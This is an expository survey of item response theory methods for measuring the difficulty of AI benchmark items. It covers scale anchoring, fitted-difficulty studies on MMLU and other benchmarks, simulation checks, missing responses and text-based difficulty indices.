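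Analysts have to choose the scale's zero point and unit. Takayama and Shimizu set the average ability of a reference group of AI models to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. An AI model then has an even chance of answering an item of difficulty 2 correctly if its ability is two standard deviations above that group's average. The same item would get a different number with a stronger reference group. Analysts can use IRT to convert between such scales, but a difficulty means little unless its reference group is reported.

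It also makes no sense to say that an item of difficulty 2 is twice as hard as one of difficulty 1, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

### Placing a new item on an existing scale

To add a new item to the scale, evaluators give it to AI models whose abilities are known, hold those abilities fixed, and solve for the item's difficulty, as in the three-model example. Similarly, they can place a new AI model on the scale by giving it items of known difficulty and solving for its ability. The items or AI models that two sets of results share are called *anchors*.

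*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) deliberately builds such a scale. It fits the one-parameter formula to a set of anchor items. When an AI model is too strong or too weak for the existing items, it generates new ones and places them on the same scale. To save effort, it keeps as anchors only items that at least one AI model in its panel solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

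Researchers can also join whole scales. Li and colleagues split 5,600 items from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, into 50 groups because fitting them all at once would have taken too much computing. This gave each group its own scale, but the same language models had answered every item, so the team could align the scales by matching the mean and standard deviation of the models' abilities. For example, if the models' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on one scale, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 on another, then a difficulty of 2.5 on the second scale becomes (2.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 1 on the first.

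Before fitting their statistical model, Li and colleagues removed some of HellaSwag's 10,042 items: those that more than 95% of the language models got right, and those that did little to separate strong models from weak ones. This helps the estimation but changes the mix of difficulties. An evaluator who wants to know what share of a benchmark is easy has to put such items back.

Joining scales also requires that both sets of results measure the same thing. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public collections, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and Stanford's HELM. The data covered 6,544 language models, but only 22 appeared in both collections. For those 22, ability estimates tended to be higher from the HELM results, even though the models and questions were the same.

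Scoring explains much of the difference. The Open LLM Leaderboard data contain the probability that a language model assigned to the correct option, while HELM recorded only whether its answer was right. A model that assigns 60% to the correct option gets 0.6 in the leaderboard data and usually 1 in HELM. When Takayama and Shimizu took each model's most probable option as its answer, its accuracy came much closer to its accuracy in HELM. Without the 22 models in both datasets, they could have mistaken the effect of scoring for a difference in ability.

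### When one ability is not enough

Under these formulas, an AI model with higher ability has a better chance on every item, as long as the discriminations are positive. The formulas therefore cannot describe one model leading on easy items and another on hard ones, which is the only case in which changing the difficulty mix reverses a ranking. Li and colleagues recommend ability scores partly because, unlike accuracy, they should not change with the mix of items. That is true if a single ability determines a model's success. If it does not, the score leaves out the differences between models that make the mix important. METR fits a steepness for each AI model rather than for each task, so its curves can show one model leading on short tasks and another on long ones.

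A single ability number can't show that a language model is strong at mathematics but weak at coding, so Takayama and Shimizu fitted each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. The formula fit some subjects far better than others. The average discrimination was 1.93 in high school government and politics but only 0.16 in high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions had a discrimination of zero. The fitted chance of success on those questions is the same at every ability, so their difficulty values are meaningless. The results mostly describe the older open models that filled the leaderboard, and the same questions might separate stronger models well.

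Evaluators can test the assumption of a single ability more directly with AI models than with people, because a model can attempt the same question many times without remembering earlier attempts. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that repeated attempts reveal each model's chance of success on each item, so evaluators can check whether any single scale accounts for those chances.

Poor fit can also expose faulty items. When strong AI models fail an item that weaker ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a study by Sang Truong and colleagues that used such signs to look for faulty questions in nine benchmarks. In the best case, experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were faulty. For one question, the grading program treated "$7.00" and "7" as different answers. Checks like this matter for any count of hard items, because an item with a wrong answer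 key looks extremely hard.

### Easy2Hard-Bench's difficulty labels

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) used these methods in *Easy2Hard-Bench* to label the difficulty of every problem in six datasets. For three datasets, they used people's results in mathematics competitions, programming contests on Codeforces and chess puzzles on Lichess. For the other three, they used the answers of thousands of language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. These datasets were GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), ARC (science questions) and Winogrande (common-sense questions about what a word in a sentence refers to).

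For the mathematics competitions and the three model-based datasets, they fitted a one-parameter formula, adding a guessing value where it helped. For programming and chess, they used Glicko-2, a rating system for chess players, because people's skill changes over time. Each attempt counts as a game between the person and the problem, so a problem that highly rated people fail to solve gets a high rating. The underlying idea is the same as Rasch's.

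Ding and colleagues then rescaled the labels in each dataset to run from 0 to 1. A competition question about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes gets 0.13, and one about the largest number of different integers in a 16 × 16 table gets 0.78. These labels are useful for comparing problems within a dataset, but a chess puzzle and a programming problem that are both labelled 0.5 are not necessarily equally hard, because no anchors connect the datasets. Labels based on people's results also don't mean the same thing as labels based on language models' results.

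Ding and colleagues checked the model-based labels against human opinion by asking 50 people which of two problems was harder. Five people judged each pair, and there were 100 pairs from each dataset. The majority agreed with the labels on 94% of the GSM8K pairs, 74% of the ARC pairs and 73% of the Winogrande pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The result for GSM8K is impressive. The lower figures for ARC and Winogrande are harder to interpret because many participants said they could not easily rank those pairs. Participants also judged how hard the problems looked without having to solve them, so the survey cannot show whether people would fail the problems that language models fail. It does suggest that people can see how much arithmetic a word problem involves, which language models of that period struggled with, but can less easily see the difficulty of a science or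 common-sense question.

GPT-4 Turbo was a poor substitute for the human judges. When it ranked 2,000 pairs, its rankings matched the labels for only 62% of ARC pairs and 60% of Winogrande pairs, so Ding and colleagues advise against relying on it for this purpose.

### What PSN-IRT found about eleven benchmarks

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2025) applied IRT to 41,871 items from 11 popular benchmarks, using the answers of 12 language models. Eight were strong for their time, such as DeepSeek-V3, and the team added four weak ones so that the easier items would still separate some models from others.

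Their method, PSN-IRT, replaces the usual estimation procedure with two small neural networks. One takes a language model's identity and produces its ability. The other takes an item's identity and produces four numbers: difficulty, discrimination, guessing and *feasibility*. Feasibility is the highest chance of success that even an extremely able model would have, so it puts a ceiling on the curve just as guessing puts a floor under it:

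P(correct) = guessing + (feasibility − guessing) × (the two-parameter formula)

Training adjusts both networks so that the formula's predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible. The item network receives only an identification code, not the question's text, so it cannot estimate the difficulty of an item with no recorded answers.

PSN-IRT correctly predicted 80% of the answers held back from training, compared with 71–72% for older ways of fitting the same formula. Its four estimated numbers for each item could still be wrong, because different combinations can give almost the same predictions. The data cover only 12 language models, so each item has at most 12 right-or-wrong answers from which to estimate those four numbers.

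Zhou and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks were too easy for the strongest language models. Many items had difficulties of around 1, while the best models had abilities above 3. With a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, a model whose ability is 2 above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of success. They also measured how steeply each item's curve rises at the best model's ability, which indicates how much room for improvement is left. GSM8K had the least room, followed by ARC-C, the harder part of ARC. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the most.

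Here "too easy" means too easy to separate the leading language models. The benchmarks could still be easier or harder than the questions people ask in practice. The strongest models have improved a great deal since the experiment, so the same items would separate them even less well today.

Zhou and colleagues think language models may have seen the answers to some items during training, because those items had unusually high guessing values. They attribute the low feasibility of items in science benchmarks to vague or badly designed questions, but the benchmark rankings suggest another explanation.

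| Benchmark | Difficulty (1 = hardest) | Feasibility (1 = highest) |
|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | 1 | 11 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 2 | 9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3 | 10 |
| MATH | 4 | 7 |
| MBPP | 5 | 8 |
| BBH | 6 | 6 |
| HumanEval | 7 | 4 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 3 |
| MMLU | 9 | 5 |
| HellaSwag | 10 | 2 |
| ARC-C | 11 | 1 |

One column is almost the reverse of the other. When hardly any of the 12 language models solves an item, a high difficulty and a low ceiling explain the answers equally well. Some of the "infeasible" questions may be broken, but others may have been too hard for the language models of the time. Someone would have to read the questions, or try much stronger models on them, to find out.

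### Accuracy on these items and on similar ones

A benchmark score can describe how well an AI model does on the benchmark's own items, or how well it would do on a larger supply of similar items. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy* in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, the US standards agency (NIST AI 800-3).

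Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same best estimate but very different uncertainty. If an AI model always gets the same 70 items right and the same 30 wrong on a 100-item benchmark, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70% every time the test is run. But another 100 items of the same kind might by chance have been a little easier or harder, so its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, at the 95% confidence level.

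According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, evaluators often fail to say whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. The standard margin-of-error formula, which gives the 9 points in this example, suits generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy. One AI model can clearly outperform another on the fixed items even when the evidence is too weak to say which would do better on similar items.

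Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with *generalized linear mixed models*, a standard statistical tool outside AI. As in IRT, each AI model has an ability and each item a difficulty. The mixed model also treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution and estimates its spread. Keller and colleagues applied this method to 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks, the "BBH" in the table) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). The margins of error were narrower than those from simpler methods, but this improvement depends on extra assumptions about how the difficulties are distributed. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

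GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions had higher fitted difficulties for the 22 language models than its physics or biology questions. The question writers had also labelled their questions' difficulty, from hard undergraduate level to expert level, but these labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the language models. The median fitted difficulty was nearly the same for every label, and the undergraduate questions varied the most in difficulty. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. Either way, an evaluator could not use those labels to build a set with a chosen mix of difficulties for AI.

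Mixed models can also show how difficulty is spread within a task. Language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question, while results on the logic problems varied more between attempts at the same question. At the extremes, an 83% average could come from always passing 83 of 100 items and always failing the other 17, or from having an 83% chance on every item, so the average alone doesn't show whether a task has a group of very hard items.

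Generalized accuracy does not predict real-world performance, because Keller and colleagues define the wider population as all potential items *similar to those in the benchmark*. If one benchmark item in five is hard, one in five is hard in this population too. Testing models A and B from the earlier 80/20 example on a million more such items would confirm A's narrow lead, but would not show that B is ahead for a user whose questions are half hard. The calculation accounts for chance in which items were drawn, but not for a difference between the benchmark's mix of easy and hard items and the user's.

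### Why published item-level results matter

All of these analyses need the full response table, but most evaluators discard it and publish only the average score. A reader who knows only that an AI model scored 84% cannot tell which items it failed, and so cannot fit an IRT model or recompute the score for a different difficulty mix.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing these results should become normal practice. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 AI models to more than 160,000 items. Each record can include the original item, the exact input the model received, and the model's settings, response and scores. The input and settings matter because the same model can look stronger or weaker depending on how the test is run and scored, as the two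 MMLU leaderboards showed.

Full records can also show that an item is hard for the wrong reason. One set of questions in an older benchmark, bAbI, is meant to test simple deduction. In a typical question, mice are afraid of wolves, Winona is a mouse, and the model must answer what Winona is afraid of. The paper grouped these questions by which AI models got them right, and the groups largely matched the correct answers. In one group the correct answer was always "sheep", and in another it was almost always "wolf". Success apparently depended partly on which animal a model tended to name, so a difficulty estimate fitted to these results would partly measure that tendency rather than how hard the deduction is.

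OpenEval still covers its datasets unevenly, with 11 to 252 AI models per dataset, and 11 are too few for precise difficulty estimates. Ding and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Takayama and Shimizu all relied on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which is now an archive and contains mostly open models. Difficulties fitted to its data show which items were hard for those models, so evaluators would need new results to learn which items are hard for the strongest systems of 2026.

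Publishing item-level results could let developers train on the questions and answers, deliberately or by accident, which would make the items look easier than they are. The paper argues that open records also help outsiders detect such training, and that evaluators can hold some items back, limit access to verified researchers or delay publication. But delay can leave difficulty estimates out of date, because newer AI models may find the same items much easier by the time the results come out.

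The other objection is the extra work of converting the answers to a common format, checking them and maintaining the collection. Evaluators don't need to run anything again, since the answers already exist.

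## Simulation studies of when fitted difficulties can be trusted

Evaluators don't know the true difficulty of a benchmark item, so they can't check a fitted difficulty against it. With real data, they can at most fit the same items twice, using different AI models each time, and see whether the results agree. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports such a comparison for all 14,042 MMLU questions. The difficulties fitted from two random groups of 500 language models had a correlation of 0.992, where 1 is perfect agreement.

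With groups that large, the difficulties hardly depend on which models happen to be in each group. But both groups came from the same leaderboard, whose models cover only 50 combinations of family and size, and the same statistical method produced both sets of difficulties. An error from either the leaderboard or the method would affect both sets alike and leave the correlation high.

In a simulation, researchers choose the true abilities and difficulties, and a computer generates responses from them. Under the one-parameter formula, for example, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly, so the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and records a correct answer if the number is below 0.73. The researchers then estimate the abilities and difficulties from the responses alone and compare the estimates with the true values.

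Fitted difficulties can rank items correctly but still misstate the difficulty mix, because measuring the mix also requires the right distances between items. Suppose three items have true difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and the fit gives −3, 0 and 3. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 because it compares only the order. But someone counting the items above difficulty 2 would find one when there are none.

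Simulation is especially useful where theory doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* avoids estimating abilities and difficulties jointly because each extra AI model adds another unknown ability, so errors in the difficulties may not disappear as models are added. Takayama and Shimizu do estimate both jointly, and they use simulations to check how large the errors are in practice.

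### Few models and thousands of items

IRT software was designed for human testing, where many people answer a modest number of questions. AI benchmarks usually have far more items and far fewer test-takers, and the models' abilities may cluster instead of following a bell curve. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how these differences affect the results. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks, generated response tables under three common IRT models, and compared four estimation methods across 18,000 simulated conditions.

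| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Marginal maximum likelihood | Averages over an assumed population of abilities and finds the item values that make the recorded answers most probable |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) | Draws many sets of possible values at random, with better-fitting sets more likely to appear |
| Variational inference | Approximates the range of plausible values with a simpler shape that is quick to compute |
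| Pseudo-Siamese network | Trains one neural network for the models and one for the items, as in PSN-IRT |

Jiang and colleagues found that classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that scale to these benchmarks can give unreliable item estimates and model rankings when there are few models or when the models' abilities do not follow a bell curve. An evaluator with thousands of items and a dozen models may therefore have no method that is both feasible and reliable.

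Earlier work was more encouraging about the fast methods. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) reports that variational inference was as accurate as MCMC and orders of magnitude faster. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) compared variational inference with marginal maximum likelihood on people's answers, then adopted variational inference because marginal maximum likelihood did not scale to larger data sets. Good results on people's answers may not carry over to a small, clustered group of AI models.

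Item difficulties can be hard to compare when the models' abilities fall into clusters. Suppose ten models have ability −2 and ten have ability 2, and two items with a discrimination of 3 have difficulties of −0.5 and 0.5. The weak models fail each item at least 98.9% of the time, and the strong ones pass each at least 98.9% of the time. About four times in five, the two items will have identical columns in the response table, and no method can then determine which is harder. Adding models with abilities near 0 would show which one is.

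Some methods also assume that abilities follow a bell curve. If they don't, the estimated difficulties can shift, no matter how many models are tested. Specialists in human testing have long questioned this assumption, because a gap between high- and low-achieving groups can produce a distribution with two peaks. Software such as *IRTest* instead estimates the shape of the distribution from the answers.

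### How many models are enough?

When fewer models are tested, it is more common for all of them to pass an item or all of them to fail it, and such an item has no finite best estimate of difficulty. If every model has a 90% chance of passing an item, a group of 12 will all pass it 28% of the time, while a group of 200 almost never will. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) identifies the same risk in small groups of test-takers.

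*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites the classical advice to have at least 200 test-takers for a stable two-parameter fit, and reports a fit with only 15. The fitting program had not converged after two million evaluations of the formula. The estimated difficulties ranged from −31.9 to 25.2, though most values normally lie within a few units of zero. A penalty kept the discriminations reasonable, but the program compensated by inflating the abilities and difficulties.

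The one-parameter fit to the same 15 models did converge, and it ranked them exactly as accuracy did. That agreement is weak evidence that the fit is sound, because when every model attempts every item, the one-parameter formula always ranks models by their number of correct answers, even if it describes the data badly.

Sun and colleagues, who use 12 models per benchmark, check the response table and whether the fit converges, then repeat the fit with one model left out. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds uncertainty estimates to the neural method of Zhou and colleagues, which originally gave only a single best value for each parameter. Checks like these can reveal unstable difficulty estimates, but not an error that affects every version of the fit. Takayama and Shimizu conclude from Jiang and colleagues' results that researchers should also test whether the fit recovers known difficulties at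 the numbers of models and items found in AI evaluation. An evaluator with 30 models and 5,000 items can simulate a table of that size from known difficulties and measure how far the estimates are from them.

Even a careful simulation may overstate the accuracy of fitted difficulties, because its answers usually vary only in the ways the formula allows. Real answers also depend on how the evaluator words and formats the prompt. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports results for 2,365 easy science questions, each put to every model in 32 prompt configurations. With a single configuration, the reliability of an item's difficulty for a given model was at most 0.65, on a scale where 1 means that the differences between items are fully repeatable. Averaging over all 32 raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. Pooling many models should also average out some of this noise,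 but much of it remains with a dozen models and one prompt each.

### When some models skip some items

Real response tables often have gaps. In the benchmark *GIM* (2026), models without image input skip the questions with pictures, and incomplete runs miss the later questions. A simple average then covers different items for different models.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives an example of how badly simple averages can mislead. A strong system of ability 2 attempts only hard items, of difficulty 1, while a weak system of ability −0.5 attempts only easy items, of difficulty −1.5. Ability exceeds difficulty by 1 in both cases, so with a discrimination of 1 each system has an expected pass rate of 73%, and the two look equally good by simple average.

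IRT can separate the two systems if other systems have tried both kinds of item. Kang tested this in four simulated settings, running each with 20 random seeds. The table compares the resulting rankings with the true ones.

| Simulated setting | Systems × items | Share of table filled | Rank correlation, simple average | Rank correlation, two-parameter IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models on the GLUE tasks | 12 × 8 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
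| Drugs in different hospitals | 10 × 6 | 65% | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars in different conditions | 10 × 6 | 60% | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products against different attacks | 8 × 6 | 67% | 0.809 | 1.000 |

The security setting had the widest range of difficulty, from simple port scans to attacks by a hostile state. One product that had mostly faced sophisticated attacks fell from second place to fifth in the simple average. IRT also recovered the correct order of item difficulty in all four settings.

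Missing entries distort the simple average much more when they depend on item difficulty. Kang varied the share of missing entries from 0 to 70% and the range of difficulties from 0.5 to 5. In the worst case, the simple average's rank correlation fell to 0.77 when entries were missing at random, and to 0.24 when systems tended to lack entries for easy items or for hard ones. IRT's rank correlation stayed at 0.993 or above throughout.

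Kang generated the answers from the two-parameter formula and then fitted that same formula to them, which, as Kang acknowledges, favours IRT. To rank a system that has attempted only hard items, IRT has to infer how the system would do on easy ones. That inference is sound in the simulation because a single ability determines performance on both. A real model might be unusually good at hard items but unreliable on easy ones, and the table would not show it.

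The simulations also used unusually precise data. Kang included only 8 to 12 systems, a worryingly small number given Jiang and colleagues' work, but each system attempted each of its items between 100 and 1,000 times, while many benchmarks record one attempt. Kang's results therefore show that IRT can correct for missing entries when the formula is right and the success rates are nearly exact, but they don't show that a dozen models are enough for an ordinary benchmark.

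Kang recommends simple averages only when the table is more than 95% full and the items are similarly difficult. In other cases, Kang recommends IRT and advises evaluators to publish both rankings. In these experiments, each system attempted at least two items and each item was attempted by at least three systems, which provided the overlap that IRT needs.

### Ability is not the same as accuracy

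A simulation can show that IRT recovers ability, but an evaluator may not be trying to measure ability. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) object that studies often replace accuracy with ability without saying so, even though two AI models with equal accuracy can have different abilities.

Suppose a test has four items, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. Model P passes only the first two and model Q only the last two, so both score 50%. When items are weighted by discrimination, P gets 4 of the 5 available points and Q gets 1, so the two-parameter formula gives P the higher ability.

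Takayama and Shimizu found this effect in MMLU's questions on high school government and politics. When they plotted ability against the average probability that models gave to the correct option, the models formed separate bands, one of which contained mostly descendants of the open model Mistral. The bands nearly merged when they weighted each question by its discrimination. This follows from how the method calculates ability, so it does not show that the differences between model families were unreal.

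The choice matters more on some benchmarks than on others. Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks, and the two rankings mostly agreed. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a rank correlation between ability and the ordinary safety score of 0.97 to 1.00 on every benchmark. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.857 for the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Average accuracy in that study was below 20% in every subject, so lucky guesses may explain part of the disagreement.

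Defenders of IRT can reply that accuracy is not neutral either, because it treats every item as equally informative. Jo and Wilson agree, and don't claim that any one definition of capability is correct. They ask evaluators to state what a higher score is supposed to mean and, where feasible, to check whether their conclusions hold under other definitions. Evaluators who want ability and accuracy to rank models the same way can use the one-parameter formula, provided every model attempts every item.

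The objection is weaker when IRT is used only to measure item difficulty. An evaluator can sort items by fitted difficulty and still score models by accuracy, reweighted to the target mix. Accuracy is also better for predicting how many user requests a system will handle correctly, since a request matters to the user whether or not it separates strong models from weak ones.

### Getting more from each model's answers

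If only a few models are available, each answer needs to provide as much information as possible. A language model that gives the correct option a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% usually both get a 1 in the response table. In November 2026, Takayama and Shimizu proposed recording the probability where it is available and a 1 or 0 where it is not, and fitting both kinds of response together. They call this *fractional-response IRT*.

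Their method chooses the abilities and item parameters that make the total of the following quantity, over all responses, as large as possible:

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Here q is the recorded response and p is the chance of success that the two-parameter formula predicts. If q is 1 or 0, the quantity is the usual measure of fit for right-or-wrong answers. The same calculation works for fractions because, if q is 0.6 for example, the quantity is largest when p is also 0.6.

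Probabilities help because they vary less than right-or-wrong answers with the same average. When the true chance of a correct answer is 50%, an answer scored 0 or 1 is always 0.5 away from it, while the recorded probabilities in the simulations had a standard deviation of only 0.11 around it. The size of the gain depends on this 0.11 figure, which Takayama and Shimizu based loosely on earlier measurements of how much probabilities change between runs.

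One simulation began with 100 models that gave right-or-wrong answers to 100 items. Adding 50 models that gave probabilities made the item estimates slightly more precise than adding 100 more that gave right-or-wrong answers. This helps considerably when a laboratory has few models to test.

Adding data can also make the estimates worse. When Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that had probabilities and added some with right-or-wrong answers, the errors in the item estimates at first grew. The method weights every response equally, so the noisier answers counted as much as the precise ones. The same thing happened with the 22 real language models that had both kinds of MMLU record. With the item parameters held fixed, the typical standard error of a model's ability was 0.13 using probabilities, 0.50 using right-or-wrong answers and 0.18 using both. Takayama and Shimizu suggest that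 future work use weights that reflect the noise in each kind of response, which might solve this.

The simulations also assume that the two kinds of response have the same average for a given model and item. The two MMLU collections probably break this assumption, since their scoring methods produced different ability estimates for the same models.

Many evaluators will not have token probabilities, because some companies do not release them and a model that reasons at length before answering has no single token probability that represents its answer. Evaluators can instead run the model on each item several times and use its pass rate, so a model that passes an item in 7 of 10 tries gets 0.7. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a related method, Beta-IRT, which works with both token probabilities and pass rates.

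## Scores computed from the item or from a single model

Judging whether a benchmark is easier than the questions people send to a chatbot requires measuring the difficulty of both. Timing people on thousands of questions is too expensive. Fitting difficulties requires marked answers from many models, and most users' questions come without an answer key. A score computed from the question itself would avoid both problems, if it predicts which questions models or people get wrong.

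### Counting features of a question's text

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Dana Paquin and Riddhiman Jain tested a text complexity index. They computed nine features from the wording of each MMLU question, leaving out the answer options. Then they checked how well these features predict the difficulties they had fitted to the answers of 1,000 open models.

| Aspect | Features |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Depth of the longest chain of operations; number of operations |
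| Grammar | Average distance between grammatically linked words; depth of the sentence structure |
| Obscure facts | Share of the text that consists of names; rarity of the words |
| Abstractness | Concreteness of the words; depth of nesting in the meaning |
| Negation | Amount of text that negations affect, after allowing for length |

Depth of reasoning takes the most work to compute. A program finds the words that signal an operation and gives each a weight, such as 1 for a simple conjunction and 4 for a conditional. It then links these words according to the sentence's grammar and finds the chain with the largest total weight. A chain of one conjunction and two conditionals would total 1 + 4 + 4 = 9.

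Paquin and Jain used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the nine features that best predicts the fitted difficulties. The *share of variance explained* is 0% if the predictions are no better than always guessing the average and 100% if they are perfect. The nine features explained 3.6% of the variance, or 3.3% on questions held back from the regression.

The nine features improve predictions of difficulty very little. Predicting the average for every question gives a typical error of 2.24, the standard deviation of the fitted difficulties, and using the nine features reduces it only to 2.20.

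The next table compares the features with other predictors, all on held-out questions. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The text encoder is a small neural network that turns the question and its answer options into a list of numbers, which are used as inputs to a regression.

| Predictor | All questions | STEM | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
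| Nine features of the question | 3.3% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| Eight features of the answer options | 6.8% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| Question and option features together | 8.1% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| Text encoder | 12.7% | 13.3% | 11.1% |
| Subject label alone | 13.5% | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| Text encoder and subject label | 16.0% | 15.8% | 14.3% |

The answer options are more informative about difficulty than the question itself. A question tends to be harder if one of the wrong options closely resembles the right one, and easier if the right option resembles the question more than the wrong ones do. But the set a question comes from, such as college chemistry, predicts its difficulty better than all 17 features combined.

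Random error in the fitted difficulties cannot explain these low figures, since two separate groups of 500 models gave almost identical difficulties. Faulty questions are a minor cause, because counting conditionals cannot reveal a wrong answer key. Other researchers had rechecked a sample of 5,984 questions and flagged 374 as erroneous. The flagged questions had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest.

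Paquin and Jain treat the encoder's 12.7% as a ceiling and conclude that no method could recover most of the difficulty from the text. Their evidence is too weak to support this. The encoder is small, and adding the subject label raised its result to 16%, even though a knowledgeable reader could usually tell the subject from the question. A larger model might well predict more. The result does show that simple counts are a poor substitute for running models on a broad set of exam questions.

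Deeper chains of reasoning make STEM questions only slightly harder. Suppose a model of average ability has a 50% chance of knowing the answer to a four-option question and otherwise guesses, so it is right 62.5% of the time. Paquin and Jain estimate that increasing the chain's depth by one standard deviation would lower this to about 57%.

Stronger models lose somewhat more accuracy from added depth than weaker ones do, but Paquin and Jain found that the effect was small once they allowed for guessing. Without that correction, the correlation between a model's ability and its sensitivity to depth was −0.77. Simulated answers with no such effect gave an even stronger correlation of −0.90, because weak models already score close to the guessing rate and have little room to fall.

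The chain-depth measure also gave mixed results on other benchmarks. After controlling for length, it was still weakly related to the number of calculation steps in GSM8K's word problems, but it did not track the human-assigned difficulty levels of MATH's competition problems.

### Why narrow sets of questions are easier to predict

Hand-made indices can do much better when all the items are of one kind. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WirelessBench*, test language models on three kinds of task from mobile-network engineering. There are 1,392 textbook problems, 1,000 tasks about dividing network capacity among users, and 1,000 similar tasks in which the user is moving. Their index is a weighted average:

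difficulty = α × steps + β × operations + γ × integration

*Steps* is the number of reasoning steps an item requires. *Operations* counts the different kinds of calculation, such as logarithms and unit conversions. *Integration* counts the fields of knowledge or tool results a solver must combine. Each component is scored from 0 to 1. Tong and colleagues set the weights by judgement, choosing 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for the textbook problems and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for the capacity tasks. An item scoring 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 on the three components would get 0.68 with the first set of weights and 0.56 with the second. The cut-off for "hard" is 0.66, so the item would count as hard only with the first set.

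The index correlated at 0.61, 0.58 and 0.67 with the share of models that failed each item in the three tasks. It therefore explained 37%, 34% and 45% of the variance (the squared correlations), around ten times what the nine features explained on MMLU. The comparison is rough, because the index predicts failure rates in a small group of models, while the nine features predict difficulties fitted to 1,000 models.

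This is partly because items in a narrow set differ mainly in how much work they require. If every item is a calculation about radio signals, a six-step item offers more chances to go wrong than a two-step one. But in MMLU, a one-line question about an obscure treaty can be harder than a long logic puzzle, and counting steps will not show it. Paquin and Jain note that in educational testing, text features explain 10–30% of the variance in difficulty, but only within uniform sets of questions.

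The same feature can also relate to difficulty differently across subjects. MMLU's STEM questions tend to be harder when they contain a larger share of names, and Paquin and Jain suggest that each name adds a condition to the problem. In other subjects names make no difference, perhaps because they help a model recall the relevant fact. A single regression for all subjects gives names less than a third of their STEM weight. The share of names was the only one of the nine features whose effect clearly differed between STEM and the other subjects in the strictest test.

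Tong and colleagues also had a worked solution for each item. Their index depends on the number of steps in that solution, so an evaluator who wanted to apply it to users' questions would first have to solve them.

Some of the success may come from how the team built the benchmark. About 74% of the items are variations produced with the help of language models, for example by changing a number or adding a constraint, so many items share a structure. The team also screened items partly by whether models' results on them matched the pattern on other items, which could have removed some of the least predictable ones. But the failure rates are rough because they come from few models, which would tend to lower the correlations.

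The index does not appear to reflect the relative difficulty of the three tasks. Its median is 0.38 for the textbook problems, 0.49 for the capacity tasks and 0.57 for the tasks with a moving user, which suggests that the textbook problems are the easiest. But GPT-4o, an older model, scored 60% on the textbook problems, 72% on the capacity tasks and 71% on the tasks with a moving user, and all the other methods tested also did worst on the textbook problems. The scores are not directly comparable, though, because the other two tasks give credit for each correct part of an answer.

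### Counting features of an image

An index for images can count pixels, measure how much of the picture matters, or estimate how cluttered it is. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualSimpleQA*, combine two of these with three other criteria. Their benchmark has 500 questions that require a model to recognise something in a picture and then recall a fact about it, such as the year in which an animated series about the pictured train first appeared. The difficulty of a question is the plain average of five numbers between 0 and 1:

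| Criterion | Makes the question harder | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Fewer pixels | 1 − scaled number of pixels |
| Relevant region | A smaller part of the picture matters | 1 − the region's share of the picture |
| Specific target | The model must identify a particular person, place or character | 1 if so, otherwise 0 |
| Text in the image | No text in the picture helps to identify the target | 1 if none, otherwise 0 |
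| Popularity of the fact | The fact is obscure | 1 − GPT-4o's rating of its popularity |

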